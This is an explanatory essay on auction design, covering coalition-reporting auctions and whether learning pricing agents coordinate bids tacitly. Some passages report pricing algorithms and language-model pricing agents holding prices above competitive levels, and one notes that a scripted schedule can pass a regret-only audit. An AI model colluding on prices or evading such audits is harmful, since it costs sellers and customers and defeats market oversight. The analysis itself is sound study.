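# Can auctions that ask bidders to report their coalitions stop tacit coordination by AI agents?

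## Auctions, coalitions and bidders that learn

Collusion in an auction means that bidders hold down their bids together and so pay less than they would if they competed. It costs the seller money and can send the goods to buyers who value them less. Collusion is hard to detect from bids alone, and Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, call the attempt perilous. Economists have therefore looked for auction rules that still work when bidders collude. Chen and Micali (2012), in *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, propose an unusual auction in which each bidder reports what the goods are worth to it and which other bidders it is colluding with. They proved that every colluding group does best when its members report both honestly.

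That proof concerns bidders who conspire, paying one another and agreeing on every move. Software now does much of the world's bidding and pricing, and it can reach a similar result without a conspiracy. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, recount simulations in which two pricing algorithms, each designed only to raise its own profit, typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Later experiments found similar behaviour in commercial language models. Whether asking bidders to report their coalitions can reduce coordination that nobody agreed to depends on how the agents learn and on what the auction designer wants to stop.

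### The second-price auction

Chen and Micali built their design on an auction that the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1961. In the single-item version, which Ausubel and Milgrom describe in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8.

With several identical units, the seller accepts as many of the highest bids as there are units. A bidder who wins k units pays the sum of the k highest rejected bids made by others. For example, a bidder who wins two units pays 23 if the highest rejected bids from others are 12 and 11. If every bidder wants only one unit, each winner pays the highest losing bid.

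Suppose a seller has two units, and four bidders want one each. Bidders 10, 9, 8 and 1 are named for what a unit is worth to them. If all four bid their values, bidders 10 and 9 win and pay 8 each. The seller takes in 16, and the winners make profits of 2 and 1.

Bidder 9 cannot gain by bidding less than its value. The other three bids set the price it would pay, which is 8, so its own bid decides only whether it buys at that price. If it bids 9, it buys whenever the price is below 9 and never when the price is above 9. A lower bid could lose it a profitable purchase without making any purchase cheaper, and a higher bid could only add purchases at a loss. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others bid. When everyone bids honestly, the goods go to those who value them most, which makes the auction efficient.

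### Coalitions and tacit coordination

The argument for honest bidding applies only to a bidder acting alone. Suppose bidders 10, 9 and 8 collude, and bidder 8 agrees to bid nothing. The two bidders who value the units most still win them, but the highest losing bid is now 1, so each pays 1. Their joint profit rises from 3 to 17, which is more than enough to compensate bidder 8, and the seller's revenue falls from 16 to 2.

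That last part depends on which bidders collude. Suppose only bidders 10 and 9 do. If both bid honestly, they make a combined profit of 3. If bidder 9 bids nothing, bidders 10 and 8 win at a price of 1, and the colluding pair makes 9 from a single unit. Bidder 8 now holds a unit that bidder 9 values more. Chen and Micali show that collusion, combined with wrong beliefs, can make such efficiency losses dramatic in Vickrey's auction.

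A coalition, in this theory, is a set of bidders who act to maximise their joint profit, can pay one another and fully coordinate their bids. Aryal and Gabrielli formalise this for firms bidding on road contracts. The bidders divide into groups, and each member acts to maximise the sum of its group's profits. Members know one another's costs, and a lone bidder counts as a coalition of one. Payments between members matter because Bidder 8 has no reason to stand aside without one. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding Rings*, found that a ring without side payments can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. A ring that can pay its members and keep new entrants out in effect holds a second auction among its members.

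Tacit coordination, by contrast, occurs when agents that each pursue their own profit hold bids or prices away from the competitive level without any agreement or messages. Economists more often call this "tacit collusion", but Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that it need not involve collusion in the legal sense and that "tacit coordination" might be the better term for lawyers. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) explain that economists call collusion explicit if firms use communication or transfers to set up or run their arrangement. Otherwise the coordination is tacit, and American antitrust law mostly does not reach it.

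The line is less clear in practice, because bidders who meet repeatedly have a substitute for money. One can let another win today and expect the favour back later. Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz, in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, cite a result that such transfers of future profit work almost as well as cash, provided the bidders are patient and can talk before each auction. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, a study of repeated auctions in which bidders see only who won before, found that a lack of communication limits what impatient bidders can achieve, but that sufficiently patient bidders can overcome this limit.

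### How a bidding algorithm learns

Most of the research on algorithmic coordination uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the present and future payoff of each action. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, study about the simplest version. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry, Q(b), for each bid b that it could make. In most rounds it makes the bid with the highest entry, and now and then it picks a bid at random to see what happens. After each round it corrects the entry for the bid it has just made:

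new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × [r + γ × (highest entry in the table)]

Here r is the profit from the round. The learning rate α sets how far one result can move the estimate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. Banchio and Skrzypacz mostly use 0.05 for α and 0.99 for γ, so the bidder learns slowly and is very patient. If bidder 10 used those settings and won at a price of 8 in every round, its profit of 2 would bring the entry for its usual bid to 2 / (1 − 0.99), or 200. One round at a price of 1 would raise that entry only to 200.35. If the price stayed at 1, the entry would climb towards 900.

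Richer versions keep a separate set of entries for each situation, or "state", such as the prices that both sides charged in the previous round. This lets the algorithm connect what it does in one round with how its rival behaves in the next. According to Nisan and Zerah, prices in the simulations are high because each seller can learn, without any programmed threat, that a price cut leads to a state of fierce competition and low profit, so it stops cutting.

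As Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Q-learning assumes that payoffs and the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. A rival that is also learning breaks this assumption, because its behaviour changes as it updates its value estimates. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, but this guarantee does not extend to several learners facing one another, which is why so much of the evidence about them comes from simulation.

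No-regret learning uses a different standard, called regret. A learner's regret is the average payoff that the best single bid would have earned if used in every round, minus the average payoff the learner earned. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other bidders do. Exponential weights, one such learning method, makes each bid with a probability that grows with the total payoff the bid would have earned so far. In Hartline's review, regret under this method is at most 2h√(ln k / n) per round, for k possible bids, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h. With 11 possible bids, payoffs up to 10 and 10,000 rounds, the learner's average payoff is at most about 0.31 below that of the best fixed bid.

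The hindsight comparison holds the rivals' bids fixed and ignores how they would have reacted to a different bid. A learner that relies only on this comparison therefore has no obvious incentive to sustain profitable coordination. Even so, no-regret learners need not compete. Nisan and Zerah proved that, in a simple market with two sellers, some no-regret algorithms can settle on arbitrarily high prices. The no-regret guarantee constrains a learner's average payoff but puts little restriction on how the learner reaches it.

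Language-model agents fit neither description neatly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes them as pretrained models that work from a prompt and carry written plans and memory from one round to the next. Researchers have no payoff table to inspect, so they have asked whether the agents reason about the risk of a price war and respond to competitors' past prices with something like reward and punishment.

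### Why repetition matters

Suppose two bidders meet every day in a second-price auction for a single item that each values at 10. If they bid honestly, the winner pays 10 and neither makes a profit. If both bid 2 instead and a coin toss settles the tie, each makes an average profit of 4 a day. In a single auction, either could do better by bidding 3, which wins for certain at a price of 2, for a profit of 8. But if the auctions continue and the first such move sends both back to bidding 10 for good, the bidder who deviates earns 8 that day and nothing afterwards, instead of 4 a day for as long as both keep bidding 2. With a discount factor δ, continuing to bid 2 is worth 4 / (1 − δ), which is at least 8 whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold for two sellers who share a market, and show that it rises to 2/3 with three sellers and to 1 − 1/n with n.

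A strategy that is dominant in a single round is no longer dominant once rivals can react in later rounds. Hartline notes more generally that repeated play can sustain cooperation even where refusing to cooperate is the dominant strategy of the single round. The theory is much weaker on how cooperation begins. Green and colleagues note that the folk theorems, which show that patient players can sustain such outcomes, do not explain how firms would come to choose them. Learning algorithms matter here because they might begin to cooperate through trial and error.

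### What "stopping collusion" can mean

A seller, a regulator and an economist may mean different things by an auction that stops collusion. One meaning is that the auction stays efficient, so the goods still go to the bidders who value them most, whatever price they pay. Chen and Micali guarantee this. But an efficient auction can still be a poor deal for the seller. The three-bidder ring took 14 of the seller's 16, even though the units went to the bidders who valued them most.

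On a stricter reading, prices must be competitive. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, defines competitive prices as those in an equilibrium of the single round, where no one can gain by changing only its own action. In the running example, honest bidding is such an equilibrium, and the price is 8. Any further effect of patience and repetition on the price is non-competitive by this definition, whether or not there is a conspiracy.

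In the most ambitious sense, stopping coordination means that it never forms. This concerns bidders' conduct, which can't always be inferred from prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), a theoretical paper on pricing algorithms, describes a market in which one seller uses a strong kind of no-regret learner and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Both earn more than they would under competition, neither threatens the other, and neither could gain by switching to another algorithm. The paper suggests that the meaning of algorithmic collusion may need rethinking. Hartline objects that collusion takes at least two, and that only the seller with the fixed distribution is behaving non-competitively. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), which studies learning sellers, accepts the distinction but still uses "algorithmic collusion"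 for any price above the competitive level. Customers pay a high price under either definition, but the difference matters to anyone designing a question that asks bidders about their partners, because the learner in that market has none to report.

### Three views

One view is that the seller should respond to collusion by asking bidders about it. The seller does not know who is working with whom, but the bidders do. *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies* (Deckelbaum and Micali, 2017), which extends the original design, keeps the assumption that the seller lacks this information. If the rules make it beneficial for a coalition to report itself, the seller can take its membership into account when setting prices.

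A rival view is that learning agents need not be asked about their coalitions, because rules that make honest bidding the best strategy already prevent tacit coordination. Simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz provide some evidence for this. Their Q-learners came to bid competitively in second-price auctions but far lower in auctions where winners pay their own bids. However, those learners kept no record of earlier rounds, so they could not make one bid depend on the last. The view is therefore better supported for agents that seek immediate profit than for agents that plan ahead.

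The remaining view is that agents coordinating tacitly have no coalition to report. An agent that has agreed to nothing can truthfully name only itself in its report while bids stay low. Those who hold this view would monitor behaviour instead. Hartline proposes doing this with a statistical audit that estimates a seller's regret from its prices and sales, without access to its source code, and fails the seller if the regret is too high.

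## The case for asking bidders to report their coalitions

The argument for coalition reports starts from a 1979 proof by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who studied mechanisms in which each participant reports only its own values. As Deckelbaum and Micali summarise the result, no such auction of several identical units can both guarantee efficiency and make honesty a dominant strategy for coalitions.

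### What bids alone cannot do

The difficulty appears even in a sale of one good to two bidders, A and B. Suppose the good always goes to the higher bidder, and bidding honestly is a dominant strategy for each bidder acting alone. Then the amount A pays if it wins must exceed the amount it pays if it loses by exactly B's bid. If the difference were smaller, A would sometimes overbid to win a good that B values more, and if it were larger, A would sometimes lose on purpose. The seller's only remaining choice is whether to add a fee or rebate to A's bill. It must be the same whether A wins or loses, and its amount can depend only on B's bid.

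Now suppose A and B share their profits. When A has the higher value, B can save A 1 by lowering its own bid by 1. To cancel that saving, the seller must raise A's fee by 1 whenever B's bid falls by 1. But when B has the higher value, A loses and pays only the fee. B then has a reason to exaggerate, because each extra 1 it bids lowers A's fee by 1 and costs B nothing. To prevent that, A's fee would have to stay fixed as B's bid changes. No fee can meet both requirements, because A's fee depends only on B's bid, and the same bid by B wins against some bids by A and loses against others.

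Chen and Micali also had to work around a related theorem about bribery. James Schummer proved, roughly, that when people's possible preferences vary enough, only a rule that ignores their reports can stop one of them from gaining by paying another to lie.

A seller can avoid these results by ignoring the bids when it sets the price. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) notes that fully collusion-proof designs reduce to posted prices, which are inefficient. Suppose two units are for sale to bidders who value a unit at 10, 9, 8 and 1. Any price between 8 and 9 would sell the units to the two bidders who value them most, but the seller does not know the values. At a price of 5, the bidder with value 8 may get a unit that the bidder with value 9 values more, and at 9.5 one unit goes unsold.

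Sellers who care mainly about revenue may accept that. *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction* (Wu, 2025) considers a seller of one good who judges each design by the lowest revenue it could bring in under collusion. The seller's best option is to post a price and then run the colluders' internal auction for them, so that the good still goes to whichever of them values it most. If the colluders already maximise their joint profit, posting the price is enough.

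Another line of research relies on colluders' ignorance of one another's private information. Che and Kim recount Laffont and Martimort's finding for procurement and public goods that the designer can prevent collusion without loss if participants' private information is statistically independent, but not if it is correlated. Chen and Micali's seller cannot rely on such ignorance, because coalition members in their model know one another's values and coordinate perfectly. Chen and Micali instead ask bidders to report more information.

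### The rules of the auction

In Chen and Micali's auction each bidder submits its value for a unit together with a coalition report, which names the bidders with whom it is colluding. A bidder who colludes with nobody names only itself, and this is an independent report. Aryal and Gabrielli restate the rules for road contracts, where the lowest cost wins and the state pays the winner. For a sale, the steps are these:

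1. The seller compares the coalition reports. There is a disagreement wherever one bidder names another as a partner and the other does not name the first.
2. If there is even one disagreement, the seller sells nothing. For each disagreement, the bidder who named an unwilling partner pays 2t, where t is a sum that the seller announced in advance. The bidder it named receives t, and the seller keeps the other t.
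3. If there is no disagreement, the seller sorts the bidders into the coalitions they reported and gives the units to the bidders with the highest reported values.
4. The seller charges each winning coalition what Vickrey's auction would charge a single bidder who won the same units.

For a single good, the last step makes the winning coalition pay the highest value reported by anyone outside it. With several identical units, a coalition that wins k of them pays the sum of the k highest rejected bids from outside the coalition. In both cases, its own members' bids are never used to set its payment. A lone bidder pays what it would in an ordinary second-price auction, so if everyone submits an independent report, the auction is a Vickrey auction.

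### Two units and a coalition of two

Suppose bidders 10 and 9 collude, while bidders 8 and 1 are independent and honest. The table compares an ordinary second-price auction with one that asks bidders to report their coalitions.

| Auction and conduct of the pair | Winners | Pair pays | Pair's profit | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, both bid honestly | 10 and 9 | 16 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
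| Second-price, bidder 9 stays out | 10 and 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| With coalition reports, both honest | 10 and 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The 9 in the last row is the sum of the two rejected bids from outside the pair, 8 and 1. In effect, the pair pays 1 for the first unit and 8 for the second. If it takes one unit, bidder 8 gets the other, and the pair pays 1 for displacing bidder 1. If it takes both, it also displaces bidder 8 and pays 8 more. Bidder 9 values the second unit at 9, so buying it raises the pair's profit from 9 to 10.

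In the ordinary auction, bidder 9's entry costs the pair an extra 15, because bidder 9 pays 8 for its own unit and raises the price of bidder 10's unit from 1 to 8. The second unit is worth only 9 to the pair, so bidder 9 stays out. The new rule removes the extra 7 on bidder 10's unit. The seller therefore earns 9, compared with 16 under honest second-price bidding. Economists call this difference of 7 a rent, meaning the profit that the mechanism leaves to a coalition so that it reports honestly. For California highway contracts, Aryal and Gabrielli put the rent at between 1.6 and 5 percent of spending.

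The pair could still lie, but no lie would earn them 10. If both members submit independent reports, the ordinary auction rules apply, and they can make at most 9. If they report their coalition but bidder 9 bids nothing, they buy one unit for 1 and again make 9.

Honest reporting also means the pair doesn't have to guess what others will bid. Wrong guesses cause the large efficiency losses that Chen and Micali found in Vickrey's auction, and a small change to the example shows how. Suppose bidders 10 and 9 expect the other two bids to be 12 and 1. Bidder 9 then expects to lose, and can cut the price of bidder 10's unit from 9 to 1 by staying out. If bidder 9 stays out but the other bids turn out to be 2 and 1, the second unit goes to someone who values it at 2, so total value is 12 instead of 19. The pair makes 9 instead of the 15 it would have made by bidding honestly. With more units,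 and more partners staying out on a wrong guess, most of the total value can be lost. In the auction with coalition reports, the pair does best by being honest under either set of bids: it makes 9 if the others bid 12 and 1, and 16 if they bid 2 and 1.

### Why honesty is dominant

Honest coalition members state their true values, name one another and name nobody else. Proving that honesty is dominant means showing that, for any coalition and any reports by outsiders, no other combination of reports gives the members a higher joint profit. The proof has three cases, depending on what the outsiders report.

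**An outsider has named a member.** Suppose bidder 8 falsely names both 10 and 9. If the pair is honest, neither names bidder 8, so the seller sells nothing and the pair collects 2t. If both also name bidder 8, the reports agree, the sale goes ahead and the seller treats all three as one coalition. The only outside bid is then 1, so the pair pays 1 for two units worth 19 and makes 18. If t were 5, the pair would prefer this to the 10 it could collect by being honest.

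The payments must therefore be large, and the seller must know a ceiling on values. Suppose the seller knows that nobody values a unit at more than 12. Two units are then worth at most 24 to a coalition, so if t is 24, one payment of t is at least as good as any sale. A coalition that reports honestly collects t for every false claim an outsider makes about a member. It could not collect more with any other report that blocks the sale, because it would only be accepting some of those claims or adding fines.

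When the outsiders' reports conflict only with each other, the seller will sell nothing, whatever the coalition reports. Honest members then pay nothing and receive nothing. If a member names an outsider, or denies a partner who has named that member, the coalition can only lose money.

**The outsiders do not disagree with one another, and none of them has named a member.** Honest reports now lead to a sale. The members could prevent it by naming an outsider, which costs them 2t. They could also stage a disagreement in which bidder 10 names bidder 9 and bidder 9 denies it. Bidder 10 then pays 2t and bidder 9 receives t, so the pair loses t and buys nothing. Partners could profit from staged disagreements if the fine were smaller than the compensation, but they always lose money when it is twice as large.

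The members could also avoid disagreements but hide part of their coalition by reporting themselves as several smaller groups. This never lowers the total bill for the same units. Each group pays the highest rejected bids from outside the group, so each smaller group starts again at the top of the list, while a single coalition works its way down one list. As one coalition, bidders 10 and 9 pay the top two rejected outside bids, 8 and 1, for a total of 9. As two independent bidders, each pays 8, for a total of 16. A hidden partner's losing bid can raise a group's bill further but can't lower it.

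Members could still name the right partners but misstate their values. The argument for honest bidding by a lone bidder also applies to the coalition as a whole. The outsiders' bids set the coalition's prices, in this example 1 for the first unit and 8 for the second. The members' own bids determine only how many units they buy and which members get one. If they bid honestly, the seller gives them another unit exactly when some member without one values it at more than the next price, which is the same rule the coalition would follow if it chose for itself.

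An honest coalition never makes a loss, because it pays no fines and buys a unit only when the unit is worth at least its price. Chen and Micali call this property coalitional rationality. It also protects lone bidders, but a member of a larger coalition may lose money unless the others compensate it.

Since honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every coalition, the seller can expect true values from everyone and give the units to the bidders who value them most. The seller doesn't have to guess who is colluding or find evidence of it afterward.

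### What the proof assumes

The most important assumption is that members of a coalition care only about their joint profit. Chen, Micali and Valiant, in *Robustly Leveraging Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions*, defend this by arguing that it is never rational for a coalition to limit its total profit, however its members plan to divide the money. They also assume that colluders can sign perfectly binding contracts, can keep their coalition secret and are confident that nobody will catch them. They chose each assumption to make the seller's task harder, because they expected auctions to move to the internet, where a seller can't stop bidders from communicating and it may be unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction.

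*Honor Among Thieves* (Bachrach, 2010) gives some reason to think real colluders could behave this way in auctions of several units under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules, which generalize Vickrey's auction. Even a large coalition can quickly work out its best joint bids, and it can always divide the gains so that no subgroup would do better by colluding on its own.

The fines make the mechanism depend more on the assumption that colluding bidders maximize their joint profit. Suppose bidders 10 and 9 agree to collude and to report it, but bidder 9 cares only about its own profit. Once bidder 10 has named it, bidder 9 can deny the partnership and collect t, which at 24 is more than it could make from any sale. In Chen and Micali's model, bidder 9 has no reason to do this because it counts bidder 10's fine of 48 as its own loss. If allies helped one another but each counted only its own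 profit, the same rule would reward betrayal, and bidder 10 would be unwise to report the alliance.

The proof holds regardless of how the members came to share a goal or whether they are people. If one company ran several bidding programs, all set to maximise its total profit, those programs would count as a coalition. Any bidders who coordinate their reports for joint gain also count as a coalition, even if they formed it only to claim the discount.

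The model places every bidder in exactly one coalition, which leaves out a bidder who colludes with different rivals under separate arrangements. It also assumes that each bidder knows what a unit is worth to it without learning this from the others' bids, and that only consequences inside the auction matter. A bidder who expected prosecutors to read its coalition report would have a reason to name nobody, so Aryal and Gabrielli conclude that the authority running the auction must be willing not to prosecute. They compare this to the leniency programmes under which competition authorities already spare cartel members who confess.

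The ceiling on values and the fines are the least realistic parts of the design. In the example, a bidder who names one unwilling partner owes 48, in a sale where honest second-price bidding would raise 16. The fines that the proof relies on also grow with the number of units, because t must be at least as large as anything a coalition could gain from the sale. The seller loses the guarantee if the ceiling is too low, but must be able to collect enormous sums if it is very high.

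Deckelbaum and Micali removed both requirements. Their mechanism for selling identical units needs no known ceiling and no large fines, and honesty remains dominant for every coalition. To achieve this, they generalised the idea of a dominant-strategy mechanism so that the seller may offer bidders any set of strategies. Deleting the fines from the original rules would not have been enough, because if bidders 10 and 9 received no compensation for a false claim by bidder 8, they would accept the claim and buy both units for 1. Deckelbaum (2014), whose doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology includes the result, describes the mechanism as "highly practical". That is a designer's own assessment, but the mechanism does answer the objection that asking about coalitions can work only if the seller can threaten ruinous penalties.

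### Where the guarantee stops

In the same work, Deckelbaum and Micali show that no mechanism can both guarantee efficiency and make honesty dominant for coalitions in an unrestricted combinatorial auction, where the goods differ and bidders may place any value on any bundle of them. This holds for every possible set of strategies, even with extra assumptions such as a known ceiling or high fines.

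An example of a kind that Chen, Micali and Valiant credit to Ausubel and Milgrom shows why bundles are harder. A seller offers a left shoe and a right shoe. An honest outsider values the pair at 10 and a single shoe at nothing. One colluder values the left shoe at 1, and another values the right shoe at 1. Under the VCG rules, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get, measured by their bids. If the colluders each bid 11 for their own shoe, both win. If either colluder were absent, the other's bid of 11 would still beat the outsider's 10. By that measure, neither colluder's presence reduces what the others get, so both pay zero. The shoes go to bidders who value them at 2 in total, although the outsider values them at 10.

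Coalition reports under Chen and Micali's rules would not fix this. A declared coalition would have to pay 10 for the shoes, so if the two are honest, they buy nothing and earn nothing. If they instead report as independent bidders and bid 11 each, they earn 2. Splitting into smaller groups can only raise a coalition's bill in a sale of identical units, but here it cuts the bill from 10 to zero. This example shows that one set of rules fails, while Deckelbaum and Micali's theorem covers every possible set.

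Chen and colleagues set a more modest goal for these harder auctions. Their mechanism guarantees that the sum of total value and revenue is at least a constant fraction of the total value that the best-informed bidder would know how to achieve by allocating the goods itself. The guarantee holds even if every bidder colludes. It also relies on a weaker account of rational behaviour, in which bidders rule out strategies that are worse than some alternative in every case, then repeat the process with the remaining strategies.

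Even for identical units, the guarantee does not cover revenue. If bidders 10, 9 and 8 form one coalition and report it, the only outside bid is 1. They win two units, pay 1 in total and make a profit of 18. The seller would have received 2 from the same three colluders in an ordinary second-price auction, so the coalition reports halve revenue that was already small. If all four bidders collude, there is no outside bid and the seller receives nothing. Chen and colleagues accept that no mechanism could do much better for a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' values, because if everyone belongs to one coalition, the seller has to take whatever price it names.

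The rules also don't discourage bidders from colluding in the first place. Bidders 10 and 9 make 3 if they stay independent and 10 if they form a coalition and report it. A seller who adopts the auction in effect accepts collusion in return for an efficient sale. That trade may suit a government that mainly wants its licences to go to the firms that can use them best, but it is a poor one for a seller who depends on the proceeds. Few sellers have adopted Vickrey's auction even without the additional report. Ausubel and Milgrom describe practical applications of it as "rare at best".

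The proof also covers only a single auction, and it doesn't consider reports that lose a bidder money in that auction but change how the others bid in the next one. Aryal and Gabrielli, who favour the design, concede that it "need not even work in a dynamic bidding environment" and ask whether running it repeatedly might encourage collusion.

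## The case that honest bidding rules are enough

Coalition reports are meant for bidders who conspire and share their profits. They may be unnecessary when the bidders are software agents that each pursue only their own profit. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so an algorithm that shifts towards the most profitable bids should end up bidding honestly. The seller would then get competitive prices without asking about partners, threatening fines or leaving anyone a rent.

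### Two Q-learners in two kinds of auction

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Banchio and Skrzypacz. They had two Q-learners compete a million times for an item worth 1 to each, and ran the experiment 1,000 times. The algorithms could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In second-price auctions, both settled on 0.95. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, the final bids varied widely from run to run and averaged 0.24. The theory of repeated games does not predict this gap. It implies that patient bidders have about the same chance of keeping their bids equal and low in either format, and suggests that taking turns winning should be easier in second-price auctions.

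Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the algorithms bid competitively because honest bidding was dominant, and rejected that explanation. They ran auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. With any weight on the winner's own bid, no strategy is dominant, because the winner then does best by beating its rival by as little as possible. Yet when that weight was small, the algorithms still always reached competitive bids. Low bids became more common only gradually as the weight grew.

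Two other explanations also failed. The first was that random experiments might miss profitable bids more often in a first-price auction. If both algorithms bid 0.35, any higher bid is an improvement in a second-price auction, but only bids up to about 0.65 are in a first-price auction. When the researchers allowed experiments only with neighbouring bids, which removes most of that difference, the results barely changed. The second was that second-price bidders stayed competitive only because they never happened to reach low bids. But when both algorithms started at 0.4 and explored enough, the second-price pair returned to competitive bids while the first-price pair kept bidding low.

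The remaining explanation is that algorithms in a first-price auction tend to return to low bids after one outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.3, then one switches to 0.35 and wins every time instead of half the time. The other starts losing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each now wins half the time again but pays more than before. Both still have a high estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.3, learned when they shared the item at that price, so they eventually drift back. The winner also gains by lowering its bid to just above the loser's, which helps bring the two together again at low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no such reason to bid less. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards low bids to the way the algorithms explored, bids fell below the competitive level in both formats. The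 good record of the second-price auction therefore depends partly on how the bidders' software explores, which the seller doesn't control.

But a seller can control what bidders learn after each auction. If the seller reveals the winning bid, an algorithm can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update every entry in its table at once instead of one at a time. Its estimate for 0.3 then falls as soon as the rival moves to 0.35, because 0.3 would have lost. In first-price simulations with this kind of updating, bids rose to about 0.9. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the policy could backfire with more sophisticated algorithms, which might store the revealed bids and use them to coordinate.

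Low bids in first-price auctions may also be more fragile than the original experiment suggests. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low bids, but these did not persist when the two Q-learners had different settings. The researchers saw no collusion when a Q-learner faced another popular kind of learning algorithm.

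### Learners that drop bad actions

Nisan and Zerah prove a result for a broad class of algorithms, which they call domination-avoiding agents, whereas simulations show only what particular algorithms did. An action is δ-empirically dominated if one particular alternative would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. With δ at 0.01, a bid is dominated after 10,000 rounds if some other bid would have earned more in at least 9,900 of them. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ for which it uses δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run, on average, whatever its rivals do.

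This is a weak condition. A learner only has to avoid actions that have nearly always done worse than one particular alternative, and may still choose an action whose average payoff has been poor. Exponential weights meets the condition, as do EXP3, a related algorithm that uses only the payoff of the action it took, and fictitious play, which makes the best response to the rivals' past behaviour.

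The theorem concerns games in which every player is domination-avoiding. An action is strictly dominated if some single alternative does better whatever the other players do. Deleting one player's strictly dominated actions leaves fewer cases for the others to consider, so some of their actions may become strictly dominated and can be deleted in turn. Nisan and Zerah proved that learners follow the same path, and that the share of rounds in which anyone uses an action removed by this process tends to zero. The learners first abandon the actions that are strictly dominated from the start. The record of past rounds is then increasingly made up of the remaining actions, against which a second layer of actions does worse than the alternatives, so the learners abandon those too, and so on.

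They apply this to the market where earlier researchers saw Q-learners charge high prices. Two sellers offer similar products, and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. Repeated deletion removes prices from the top and bottom of the list until only those close to the competitive price remain. If the possible prices are at most 0.1 apart, two domination-avoiding sellers will end up within 0.2 of the competitive price in almost every round.

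A no-regret guarantee is not strong enough to keep prices competitive. In Nisan and Zerah's counterexample, production costs nothing, every customer buys from one of two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in about 99 percent of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, switching at the same time. Each earns an average of 9.90 a round, half of it from the rare expensive rounds. A seller that had always charged 8 would have taken most of the customers in ordinary rounds but missed the large profits, and would have averaged about 7.1. The best fixed price, about 993, would have averaged 9.82. Since this is less than 9.90, neither seller has any regret, even though the price is always at least five times the competitive level. A domination-avoiding seller would not keep charging 1,000, because a price of 993 would have earned more than a price of 1,000 in every round.

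Sellers are unlikely to drift into such a pattern by accident. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, describe how no-regret algorithms could produce one. Each algorithm follows a schedule fixed in advance as long as the other does, and switches to a standard learning method if the other departs from it. That looks more like an agreement written into software than tacit coordination. But an auditor who checks only for regret would pass both sellers.

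The theorem does not cover Q-learners of the kind that raised prices in the simulations, which Nisan and Zerah attribute to what those algorithms maximise. Memory alone would not exclude them, since an agent that runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each remembered situation is still domination-avoiding. But when two equal bidders share an item at a low price, bidding slightly more earns more in that round, so a domination-avoiding bidder must eventually do so. A Q-learner with memory can hold back because it also counts the profit it would lose later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since "sufficiently clever" agents will not meet the definition. A seller can therefore rely on the proof more for simple bidding software than for agents that plan.

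### Honest bidding is only weakly dominant

Even short-sighted learners can leave the seller in a second-price auction with low revenue. The theorem rules out only strictly dominated actions, and a low bid is usually just weakly dominated, meaning that it never does better than the honest bid but often does equally well.

In this example, two units are for sale to four bidders, who value a unit at 10, 9, 8 and 1. Bidder 8, who values a unit at 8, is choosing among three bids. It wins a unit if it bids more than the second-highest of the other three bids, and that second-highest bid is the price it pays. The table gives its profit from each bid at four such prices. The last column gives the seller's revenue when the other three bidders are honest, which makes bidder 8's price 9.

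| Bidder 8's bid | Profit at price 9 | Profit at price 6 | Profit at price 3 | Profit at price 1 | Revenue if the others are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

No bid beats 8 in any of the profit columns. But if bidders 10 and 9 are honest, bidder 8 always faces a price of 9, and all three bids earn it nothing. A domination-avoiding learner may therefore keep using any of them. The units still go to bidders 10 and 9, but the seller may collect 4 instead of 16, even though bidder 8 hasn't agreed to anything and gains nothing from bidding low. The auction with coalition reports has the same weakness, because it becomes a second-price auction when every bidder names only itself.

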